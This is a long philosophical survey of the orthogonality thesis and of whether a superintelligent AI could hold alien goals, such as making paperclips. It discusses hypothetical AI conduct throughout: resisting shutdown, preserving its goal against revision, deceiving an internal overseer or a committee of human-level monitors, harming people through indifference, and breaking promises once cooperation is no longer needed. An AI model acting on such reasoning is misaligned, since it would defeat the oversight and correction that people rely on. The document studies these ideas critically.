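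Anscombe thought that if we keep asking what someone wants a thing for, the questions must end in an answer of a particular sort. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, gives the example of a farmer who wants to go to market to buy a Jersey cow, because any farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to ask why he wants what he could do with. "I enjoy it" and "it's healthy" seem to end the questions in the same way. But Anscombe requires, in a passage *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes, that the good quality the person sees in the thing "must really be one of the many forms of good", even if the person is wrong to think the thing has it. A machine could not satisfy her by replying that paperclips are good because they are paperclips.

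If Anscombe is right about all agents, a machine that maximises paperclips doesn't want anything, however cleverly it behaves. Gosling's example of breakfast casts doubt on this. A man on holiday searches a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He is surprised when someone asks what the good of breakfast is, because he has always eaten it and never thought about why. He could invent a justification, but it would not be the reason he set out. Gosling allows that this may be poor reasoning, but the man still has an aim and is planning how to achieve it. People don't normally question wanting breakfast because they eat it too, which suggests that they may stop asking for reasons when they reach something familiar, whether or not it is good.

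Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that Anscombe conflates two kinds of puzzlement. We may not understand what a person wants, or we may understand it and not see why anyone would want it. "I want a fish" usually means one thing in a restaurant and another on a riverbank, and we fill in the rest from what we know about people. We can't do that with "I want a saucer of mud" because people have no usual use for saucers of mud. But if the man says he wants somebody to bring him one and place it in his hands, we understand him perfectly well, and that is precisely why we think he is weird.

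That seems right, and it distinguishes a goal that looks pointless from one we lack the concepts to describe. Lenman allows that a creature could have a single desire, such as to go on eating plankton, but doubts it would ever form the concept of a reason. The paperclip maker might be like this, with a goal but nothing it would recognise as a justification for it.

Yao proposes a different limit on desire. She thinks people can want things they see nothing good in, but only if those things are naturally attractive to human beings. Because this limit comes from human nature, a machine that fell outside it would be unlike us but could still have goals. Yao also connects understanding people's desires with being able to resent or admire them for what they do. Perhaps resenting the paperclip maker would make no more sense than resenting a wave, but the machine would be just as effective at pursuing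 its goal.

Anscombe's man, who wants mud, could be making an error, acting on a compulsion or pursuing a goal. If he believes that holding mud cures gout, he is making an error, and a doctor can correct it. If the urge distresses him and he would take a pill to remove it, he has a compulsion. But if he calmly fetches a spade, looks for wet ground and refuses the pill, it is hard to see why the mud would not be his goal.

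### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about pain and pleasure on every day of his future except Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

He knows that the operation will hurt and that he will be the patient, so he isn't making an ordinary error. He also plans around Tuesdays calmly and efficiently, which doesn't look much like a compulsion. But unlike the nest birds, he is in conflict with himself. Every Tuesday he regrets the arrangements he made earlier in the week and would undo them if he could.

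*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's attempt to make a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays seem less irrational. In her version, he remains indifferent when Tuesday comes and feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so it is sensible for him to get painful things over with on that day. The blog post objects that this man wants to avoid suffering, as most people do, and doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him.

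To isolate the strange preference, the post offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the experience, and on Tuesday it can also make him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't protect him. Choosing Wednesday would show that he cared about suffering all along, while choosing Tuesday would show that he really is indifferent to Tuesdays, which the post still calls irrational.

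Most people will probably agree, but it is hard to say what he gets wrong. He predicts the pain correctly and chooses effective ways to get what he prefers. Bostrom takes no position on whether the preference is irrational, and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. Unlike the nest birds' interests, his preference involves only familiar things, pain and the days of the week, and it baffles us because of how he combines them.

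### Goals in concepts that people lack

A visitor from a society without money could watch a central banker read reports, attend meetings and announce a number, but he wouldn't know what these activities were for, because he would have no concept of a price, let alone inflation. He couldn't say what she was trying to achieve, even though she was hiding nothing from him and many people would share her goal.

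A superintelligence might leave people in the visitor's position. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) use "alien content" for meanings that human languages cannot express. In their main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system everything they have, including medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. The system finds a crucial factor and points to some places where it is present: certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure.

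The factor might be an unknown disease, which would need only a name. But it might fit none of the categories people use to sort causes, such as "disease" or "violence", and the researchers would hardly know what to look for. They could coin the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash. Cappelen and Dever think this definition is too easy, because it would let the researchers talk about the factor without understanding it, just as anyone can invent a word for whatever a line of Greek means without knowing any Greek.

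In this example, people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a mapmaking system that is free to improve its own methods. It might adopt an unfamiliar geometry and mix relations of space, time and politics, until nobody could recognise the result as a map. Even when a program prints an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the words mean what they would mean if a person wrote them.

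These examples concern what a machine represents, not what it wants, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that familiar AI systems have anything like desires. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities) points out that an agent's goals depend on how it represents the world. A machine can't aim at paperclips unless it can represent them. If it can represent the factor common to the patients, the birds and the weather, it could in principle aim to increase that factor. People might watch it move patients between wards and drive birds south without being able to say what it was trying to achieve.

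According to the essay, some of a machine's concepts would probably remain familiar to people. There may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. Physics has changed completely since the ancient Greeks, while ideas about dogs have not, and an advanced machine would probably keep revising physics. This is conjecture. If it is correct, people could still describe a goal about paperclips, but perhaps not one about the basic structure of matter.

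A familiar goal could also turn into a foreign one. Chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston and later concluded that it didn't exist. The essay discusses the risk that a machine might similarly stop believing that human beings exist, because its new theory of the world divides things up differently. If its builders had told it to protect human beings, nobody could be sure what it would do next. Cappelen and Dever raise a related problem about Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human. People can't give that instruction to a machine that has no concept of injury, though they may be able to find a close enough concept among those it has.

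Someone who lacks a concept may still be able to learn it. The visitor could learn about money, and a patient teacher could have explained air conditioning to someone in the eleventh century. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever are more hopeful about understanding lions, which are like us in many relevant ways, than about understanding the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no recognisable goals. They reject the view, which they associate with Donald Davidson, that we could always find a translation, but they think we could often use a human concept that serves a similar purpose. It is unknown whether any goal would remain permanently beyond our understanding.

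### Alien without being hostile

Hostility has little to do with how foreign an agent's goals are. An invading army is hostile, but everyone understands why it wants the land. A bird that arranges thirteen stones in its nest harms nobody, even though its goal is alien to us.

A mind with such remote interests might still not leave people alone, because remote interests can require ordinary things. Suppose a machine wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay's beaches, and there are a thousand trillion (10^15) of them. At a million grains a second, the count would take about 32 years. To finish sooner, the machine would have to build more counters, which take up land and use electricity. Swimmers carry away sand on their feet and spoil the count, so it would have reason to keep them off the beach. After finishing, it could count again to reduce the chance of a mistake, and a machine calculating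 the digits of pi would never finish.

Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, because these help achieve almost any final goal. An islander who tried to switch off the sand-counter would therefore meet resistance, and might reasonably mistake it for hatred.

Indifference also removes the usual reason to avoid harming people. Suppose a machine can make a billion paperclips by flooding a valley with a town in it, or one fewer by building elsewhere. If it cared even slightly about the townspeople, it would build elsewhere, but if it didn't care about them at all, it would flood the valley for the extra paperclip.

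In the dialogue in If Anyone Builds It, the first bird argues that a civilisation that had spread among the stars would surely put the right number of stones in its nests, since this would take only a tiny fraction of its wealth. The other bird answers that the aliens might spend leftover wealth on a low priority, but correct nests would not be a priority for them at all.

Indifference doesn't always lead to harm. If the machine would end up with fewer paperclips by flooding the valley, it would leave the town alone. But the more capable it became, the fewer resources it would need to flood a valley, and the less often this tradeoff would protect anyone.

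## The argument that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reply to sceptics who think there couldn't be a superintelligent machine that would flood a valley to make one extra paperclip. He argues that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other.

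Bostrom uses "intelligence" here to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. This is narrower than his definition of superintelligence, which also mentions general wisdom, and critics dispute whether he can keep to the narrow meaning.

### Three versions of the thesis

The words "in principle" leave room for claims of very different strength. The possibility version is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. The no-extra-difficulty version, which Yudkowsky gives in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself. Creating an agent that wants paperclips would involve no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get them. The no-correlation version is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the minds people will actually build. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky asserts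 this, but the name "orthogonality" suggests it, since statisticians sometimes call uncorrelated variables orthogonal.

| Version | Claim | A conclusion that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal | High intelligence does not guarantee good goals |
| No extra difficulty | Pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it | A paperclip maker would be no less capable than a kinder machine |
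| No correlation | In the minds people build, intelligence and goals are unrelated | Learning that an AI is very intelligent should not change anyone's guess about its goals |

The possibility version is enough for some practical arguments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws only a modest conclusion from it. Training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power, so its builders should not be extremely confident before deployment that it won't seek power. Yudkowsky also draws a hopeful conclusion. If almost any goal is possible, a kind one is too, although a machine that its builders had failed to make kind would not correct their mistake.

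None of the versions of the thesis shows that a superintelligence will probably have terrible goals. If every developer succeeded in building kind machines of varying intelligence, intelligence and goals would be uncorrelated, and all the machines would be kind. To predict bad goals, we need to know how developers choose goals and how well their methods instil them, and *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that the thesis has no bearing on this.

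Evidence about existing systems also bears on what people are likely to build. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that modern language models agree closely with human judgements and very little with the conduct of machines in science fiction, and treats this as a challenge to the thesis. The result may challenge the no-correlation version, but the behaviour of existing systems can't show that a paperclip maker is impossible.

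### Goals that do not fit

Even the possibility version is false if taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that an agent might want to be much less capable, or to impress people who want it to be less capable. Such an agent could start out intelligent but would not stay that way for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent.

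Other goals are too big for any agent to use in making decisions, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. Small minds reach this limit sooner, and Bostrom accepts that a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complex motivations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* says this kills the thesis "stone-dead". It does refute the claim that every level of intelligence can go with every goal, but it hardly matters here, because a superintelligence would have more than enough capacity to represent a goal like making paperclips.

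A goal can also concern the agent's own workings. Yudkowsky's example is making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. This goal specifies how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve. Some designs rule out certain goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an extremely capable agent, can only care about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, so it could not want more diamonds to exist. The thesis requires only that each goal suit at least one possible design.

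Armstrong therefore restricts the thesis to goals that are not impossibly complex and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. It still covers goals about paperclips, grains of sand and digits of pi.

### Hume on reason and desire

The oldest support for the thesis is the philosopher David Hume's 1739 argument that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) illustrates this with a walk to the store. You can use reason to work out which way to go and why you should take money, but you would never set out without some passion, such as an aversion to hunger or a desire to impress a guest with dinner.

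The argument is that intelligence gives an agent truer beliefs and better plans, but these lead the agent to act only if they bear on something it already wants. On this view, an agent that became superintelligent would get better at satisfying the desires it has, but greater intelligence alone wouldn't give it a new final goal.

The argument that any goal can go with any level of intelligence does not require reason to be powerless. Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions can make the argument sound more extreme than it is, because readers commonly take the remark to mean that reason is powerless, as Millican (2023) notes in *Hume*. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could still use reason to discover that its factory stood on a flood plain, and its goal would then give it a motive to move.

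Yudkowsky relies on an even weaker claim, that questions of fact can be separated from questions about what is better. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a question of fact, and a machine could choose all its actions by answering such questions. It would never consider what human life was worth, just like the aliens who never ask whether a nest is correct.

Hume's argument shows at most that intelligence doesn't create final goals, so some final goals could still be incompatible with intelligence. A creature that cared only about its next meal, for example, might never learn enough to become clever. The philosopher Leonard Dung says in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an opponent of the thesis has to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities unless it has particular final goals.

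Many philosophers also reject Hume's theory because they think some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is cruel, can motivate a person without any separate desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if they are right. An agent might have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do, as a smoker may be moved by the belief that he ought to stop and still light a cigarette. This reply concedes a lot to Hume's critics, and it is hard to rebut because their view sets no limit on how strong a desire can be.

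Bostrom also suggests that an agent could be extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate action. This is easy to accept for a brilliant planner but harder to accept for a mind that surpasses people in practically every field, including ethics. Whether moral truths would motivate any mind that understood them is a separate dispute. Finally, he suggests that a mind could be so alien that nothing in it works as beliefs and desires do in us. He adds that this would support the thesis only if someone could build such a mind to pursue any given goal, a condition that comes close to assuming the thesis.

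### Making cubes for pay and for their own sake

The payment argument starts from what people could plainly do, and it needs no theory of motivation. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. *If Anyone Builds It* instead imagines someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person wouldn't give up on noticing that cubes are boring, unless something more interesting paid just as well.

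The argument has four steps:

1. For enough pay, a capable mind could make titanium cubes very efficiently.
2. To do so, it would estimate how many cubes each plan would yield and look for plans with a high yield. Its reason for wanting cubes plays no part in these calculations.
3. Another mind could make the same calculations and act directly on the results, without any pay.
4. So a mind could want cubes for their own sake and be just as good at making them.

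This argument covers only goals that someone could achieve if paid to. For example, no amount of money would enable anyone to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A mind that wanted this for its own sake would also fail, but because the goal is impossible, so it is not a counterexample.

Yudkowsky also gives two conditions under which the no-extra-difficulty version would be false. The first is that a cube-maker could keep going only because some defect stopped it from noticing that cubes were pointless. The person working for pay has no such defect, and so could be cleverer. The second is that some goals were especially hard to keep while a mind rewrote itself. He reports, with some caution about the wording, that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a significant probability to something like this. Perhaps only certain goals would stay stable in a powerful mind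 that reflects on itself, and these might not include goals friendly to humans. In that case, the no-extra-difficulty version would be false, but people would be no safer.

The second step is the most doubtful. A woman who sells cubes wants her children to eat, fears injury, hates debt and gets curious about a neighbour's new furnace. These concerns affect what she notices. If she smells gas, she leaves the workshop at once, without estimating the effect on cube production. The cube-maker has none of these concerns, and it is not obvious that it could do the calculations equally well without them.

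Yudkowsky answers that a machine can pursue such things as instrumental goals. It doesn't need to enjoy science to see that studying electromagnetism now will mean more cubes later. Someone who says it would fall behind for lack of curiosity is claiming to know a better way of making cubes than the machine does. If the machine is at least as clever as that critic, it will also know the better way and use it.

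This assumes that the machine can work out what is worth attending to. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a mind with one separate goal could not do so because of the frame problem: the facts that might matter to a decision, and the possible consequences of each action, multiply too fast for any mind to check them all. Animals cope because evolution has given them a large stock of ready-made reactions. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry without having to think about poison. Heylighen considers a paperclip maker that lacks such reactions and tries to remove every obstacle to its plans. It would have to consider rust, termites, meteorites and nesting birds, the ways of dealing with each, and how those interact, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites brings rust. There would be too many possibilities for even a computer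 using every particle in the universe to check.

He is right that no mind could search everything, but people and chess programs don't search everything either. Leela makes a strong move after a second or two because it learned in training which moves deserve attention, and its only goal is still to win. A cube-maker could similarly learn that the smell of gas matters and that nesting birds usually don't. These habits of attention would help it make cubes without being extra final goals.

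However, animals came to want many things that once merely helped them survive. People, for example, enjoy sweet food without thinking about survival. A cube-maker that picked up its habits through training might similarly come to want some of the things it had learned to look for, and it would then have more than one goal. So the payment argument makes a good case that a pure cube-maker is possible, but a weaker case that a mind that had to learn about the world would become one.

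Dung leaves a related question open. Existing methods can train a system to excel at pursuing a very simple reward, such as a video game score, provided that the reward doesn't come too rarely. Nobody knows whether training on almost any reward could also produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

### What designers would have to be unable to do

Armstrong instead asks what would follow if the thesis were false. There would be some goal, G, that no efficient agent in our world could have. A designer with unlimited intelligence who wanted G would try and fail to build such an agent, as would a human society with a million years and enormous resources. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. A rich society that badly wanted G could not pursue it effectively either, since Armstrong counts the society itself as an agent. He thinks this last consequence contradicts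 everything we know about human nature.

As Armstrong says, these consequences all follow from the first claim, so the list shows how much a sceptic has to deny but adds no separate evidence. The example of the society has the same weakness as the payment argument, because people who devoted themselves to cubes would still have ordinary wants, such as food.

One of Armstrong's designs meets that objection. People will do almost anything for an employer who pays them or a gunman who threatens them, and a single machine could contain both sides of such a relationship. One part would be intelligent and want to survive. The other, which could be quite simple, would only measure progress towards G and punish the first part for falling short. The machine would keep whatever everyday aims intelligence requires, and would seem from the outside to pursue G. But it is doubtful that G would be its final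 goal, because the intelligent part would want only to avoid punishment and might find deceiving the simple part easier than making cubes.

Another design separates the goal from the intelligence completely. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately, and connects it to an ordinary agent that wants cubes. The agent asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and takes the one that yields the most cubes. Together they form a superintelligent cube-maker. A sceptic who denies that this is possible has to say that nobody could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

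Armstrong also proposes having a committee of human-level machines check everything a superintelligence does and hold it to the goal G. He concedes that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any overseers, and a mind that outwits people in every contest presumably could.

He directs these arguments mainly at the view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. Designers who wanted something else and suspected this might happen would try everything they could to prevent it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that the arguments are weaker against the more modest view that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

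The published version of *General purpose intelligence* is more cautious than an earlier draft. In the draft, Armstrong defended the claim that if people could build superintelligent machines at all, they could build them with more or less any goals. In the published version, he claims only that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, and writes that he has not proved this for agents people could build. Even if he had, most practical ways of building a superintelligence might lead to a narrow range of goals.

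### Is "orthogonal" the wrong word?

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that something like a paperclip maker seems possible but thinks "orthogonal" is a bad metaphor. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects both the no-extra-difficulty version of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She calls the relation oblique because she thinks becoming more intelligent changes some of what an agent wants without leading all agents to want the same thing.

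An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and one that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs.

Taylor also argues that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If he has tea, he will pay a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. He is then back where he started and three pence poorer. A cleverer man would notice and change his preferences. So intelligence does affect what someone wants, and a very intelligent mind is unlikely to have some kinds of inconsistent preferences. But it affects how preferences fit together more than what they are about, since someone who always prefers more titanium cubes to fewer is perfectly consistent.

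She also argues that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart. Suppose a farmer thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, and values a wheat crop at 8 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, and barley at 3 and 6. Wheat averages 5 and barley 4.5, so she sows wheat. Her neighbour thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as a dry one, but he cares half as much about what he harvests in a wet summer, so his wet-summer values are 4 for wheat and 1.5 for barley. His averages are about 3.3 and 3, exactly two-thirds of hers, so he sows wheat too. They would rank any other crops the same way, so nobody could tell from their choices which of them had which beliefs and values.

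Everyone accepts that intelligence changes beliefs. Taylor argues that if the line between beliefs and values can be drawn in many places, intelligence is unlikely to leave everything on the values side unchanged. She notes that the payment argument itself replaces a value, the desire for paperclips, with a belief that aliens will pay for them. As people became more intelligent, they might change their minds about what the aliens would reward.

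Taylor considers a possible reply, that an agent's values and its most basic assumptions could together form a part that more thinking doesn't change. She doubts that anyone could isolate this part. Human brains don't seem to be organised that way. A designer might try to build a machine that way, but she expects that, with enough computing power, programs inside it would develop aims of their own and take over.

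Readers of her post replied that her arguments don't refute the possibility version, which seems right, since Taylor doesn't claim that any coherent goal is out of reach for an intelligent agent. One also argued that unless all superintelligences end up with the same values, it matters just as much which values they have. Taylor answered that it matters less, because people would have less influence over the result and would have to translate their values into unfamiliar terms. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about three degrees from complete convergence, though she isn't sure what question she is answering. A reader suggested sixty degrees. Neither explains how to measure the angle, so "oblique" is no more precise a metaphor than "orthogonal".

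### When a mind's concepts grow

Taylor's remaining worry is about the concepts a mind uses to state its goal. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at about the human level, but it might seem arbitrary to one that thought in terms of fundamental physics. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, counts having to constantly translate between physics and paperclips as a disadvantage, and predicts that paperclip makers would lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. The essay grants that strange minds are possible, so its argument is about which minds would win a competition. The disadvantage may also be small, because any machine that runs factories and keeps track of competitors already has to think about medium-sized objects.

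According to a critique based on semiotics, the study of signs, a goal is a sign in the agent's mind and gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. On this view, those relations change as the agent learns, and so does the goal. Suppose engineers train a machine to find yellow cheese in the mazes of a video game, then put it in a maze where the cheese is white. A simple machine may go after other yellow things. A superintelligent one might realise that the maze is part of a game and aim to create a new game with yellow cheese in it, which is a goal the simple machine can't represent. If the critique is right, goals become more complex as minds become more intelligent, and a very intelligent agent could not have a very simple goal.

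The obvious reply is that a richer idea of a thing can still be an idea of the same thing. A child and a chemist may both want a glass of water, and the same glass would satisfy them both, even though the chemist knows far more about what is in it. Similarly, an observer could describe both machines as wanting yellow cheese. People who have to live with such a machine care much more about what it will bring about than about how complicated its own account of its goal is.

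This reply works only while the new concepts sort things the same way as the old ones. A cube-maker that learned some chemistry would discover that titanium forms a thin layer of oxide in air, so none of its cubes was pure titanium. It would also find that none had perfectly straight edges at the scale of atoms. It would have to decide which objects were close enough to count, and its original goal might not determine the answer. Two cube-makers that started with the same goal could decide differently and end up filling warehouses with different things. To that extent the critique is right that learning can change what a mind is trying to achieve, but neither machine would have come closer to caring about people.

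The critique gives one reason to expect a machine to have human concerns. A machine that learned a human language would also learn how people use words such as "should", and their goals would probably influence its own, though with exceptions. Heylighen similarly argues that language models absorb human values together with human knowledge. These arguments count against the no-correlation version for machines that learn from human writing, but not for a machine that had learned chemistry and metalworking entirely by experiment.

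## Whether "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout the argument

Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly when he argues that it can go with almost any goal than when he defines superintelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this difference undermines the usual case for expecting a catastrophe. They set out that case as two premises and a conclusion:

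1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise, that people would lose control of a superintelligent machine, concerns general intelligence, which is the whole range of human abilities raised to a higher level. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding and carrying out ways to reach any given goal. An argument fails if a word changes meaning between its premises. For example, "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" don't show that no feathers are dark, because "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

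General intelligence plausibly includes the instrumental kind, but Müller and Cannon don't think this saves the argument, because general intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worth doing, and stop. So the second premise would hold for only the instrumental part of such a mind.

The argument might instead use the instrumental sense throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, already has superhuman instrumental intelligence and endangers nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the electricity it runs on. They call this moving to a wider frame and treat it as a mark of general intelligence. A machine that could do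 this should also be able to consider whether winning matters.

### What a Go program could think

Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved program, AlphaGo+++. They say that if the usual argument were right, it would need to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also list ten thoughts that would have to be out of its reach, including that stabbing people hurts them and is best avoided, that some things matter more than winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others. They find it arbitrary that a mind could think of robbing a bank but could not think that some goals are better than others.

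In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online thread where the paper's authors discussed it with readers, one reader asks you to imagine that someone has locked all of humanity in secret prisons and put you alone into a lifelike simulation that contains a Go board. If White wins, everyone goes free. If Black wins, the captors will torture everyone forever, including your children. You are certain of all this, and you know that the people around you are simulated and feel nothing. You would bribe whoever was playing Black to lose, protect your own life and gather all the power you could. If someone told you that some things mattered more than winning at Go, you would think he had misunderstood the situation.

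So a person with every normal human ability could behave just like AlphaGo+++ and still be able to think all ten thoughts. But the example doesn't show that a mind could care about Go for its own sake, because the person would be playing to save their children and everyone else.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two senses. The machine may be able to consider it, or may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, but its intelligence makes it less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström suggests that "killing all humans has negative utility", another of the ten thoughts, may be false for a machine that measures utility in games won, because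 its utility stays the same if the killing doesn't change how many games it wins.

This depends on taking "utility" to mean the machine's own score. In the online thread, the people who wrote the list explain that they meant the older sense, pleasure and pain, in a similar item. In that sense the thought is presumably true, and the machine could know it. Another reader answers, for both senses, that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. For example, a Go program might write an excellent essay on suffering and then do whatever helped it win.

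Some of the ten thoughts would even be useful to the superintelligence. It would have reason to make its goals consistent, because inconsistent goals waste effort. It would also have reason to keep a promise while it needed people's cooperation, but not once breaking the promise improved its chances of achieving its goals.

### Would it change its goal?

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a generally intelligent mind might keep a goal such as making paperclips. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but not do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them and still not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

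Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also rejects two of the four. A superintelligence can do whatever people can do, so it would be able to reflect. In AI research, a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so a "revised goal" that did not affect its actions would not be its goal.

He is less sure whether a superintelligence would reflect. It would constantly review its instrumental goals, such as which factory to build next. How often it would question its final goal is unclear, and he thinks this may depend on its design. People seem to step back from their lives more than other animals do, but he admits that extending this pattern to a superintelligence is a wild extrapolation. It could also start reflecting too late. One reader in the thread jokes about a machine that asks whether Go matters only after it has destroyed all life and spent thirty million years proving theorems about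 the game.

His main disagreement with Müller and Cannon is about revising goals. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maker to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom counts this tendency, called goal preservation, among the instrumental goals that very different agents would share. Dung likewise says that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal but might have no motive to change it.

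The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems mattered more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not just to make paperclips. He concedes this answer is a little circular, because it assumes a mind can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

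Whatever the machine did, he could say that its final goal hadn't changed. If it kept making paperclips, that was its goal, and if it stopped, it had really wanted something else. In that case, "final goals don't change" is true by definition and can't help anyone predict what a particular machine will do.

Goal preservation is more useful as a conditional claim. If a machine chooses whatever it expects to yield the most paperclips, and it can change its own goal, it will normally choose to keep the goal it has. This gives it a motive to preserve its goal but not necessarily the ability. Another reader of the paper remarks that keeping a goal stable while improving oneself is difficult. A machine that rewrote its program many times might lose its goal through an error.

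### The Mount Kebnekaise bargain

Häggström also describes a case in which a paperclip maker would deliberately change its goal. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures it, reads its program and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maker works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

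This works only if the machine believes its captor. Suppose obeying yields 10^17 paperclips if the captor is honest and none if it is bluffing, while refusing yields none if the captor is honest and 10^18 if it is bluffing. If *p* is the probability that the captor is honest, the expected number of paperclips is *p* × 10^17 from obeying and (1 − *p*) × 10^18 from refusing. Obeying is better only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the captor offered ten times as many paperclips, any probability above 50% would be enough.

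The outcome also depends on how the machine makes decisions. Häggström notes that it would accept the bargain under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. Supporters of that theory want an agent to be immune to this sort of blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that is known to refuse.

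A machine that accepted the bargain would be giving up its goal to serve that same goal, as a father might take a pill that made him stop loving his children if kidnappers would otherwise kill them. The machine would not have discovered that ecosystems are valuable. Its new goal depends entirely on who makes the threat, so a captor that wanted sand counted could have used the same bargain to make it want to count sand.

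### Is all intelligence instrumental?

Häggström concludes that the argument for catastrophe requires only instrumental intelligence, and he doubts that there is any other kind. The paperclip maker's reasoning serves the aim of having more paperclips even when it leads the machine to abandon that aim. Häggström struggles to think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and until someone finds a clear example, he thinks it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental.

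Müller and Cannon try to show the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But she is still looking for a means to victory and doesn't ask whether her country ought to win. In another of their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. He has remembered something he already wanted, rather than acquired a new final goal.

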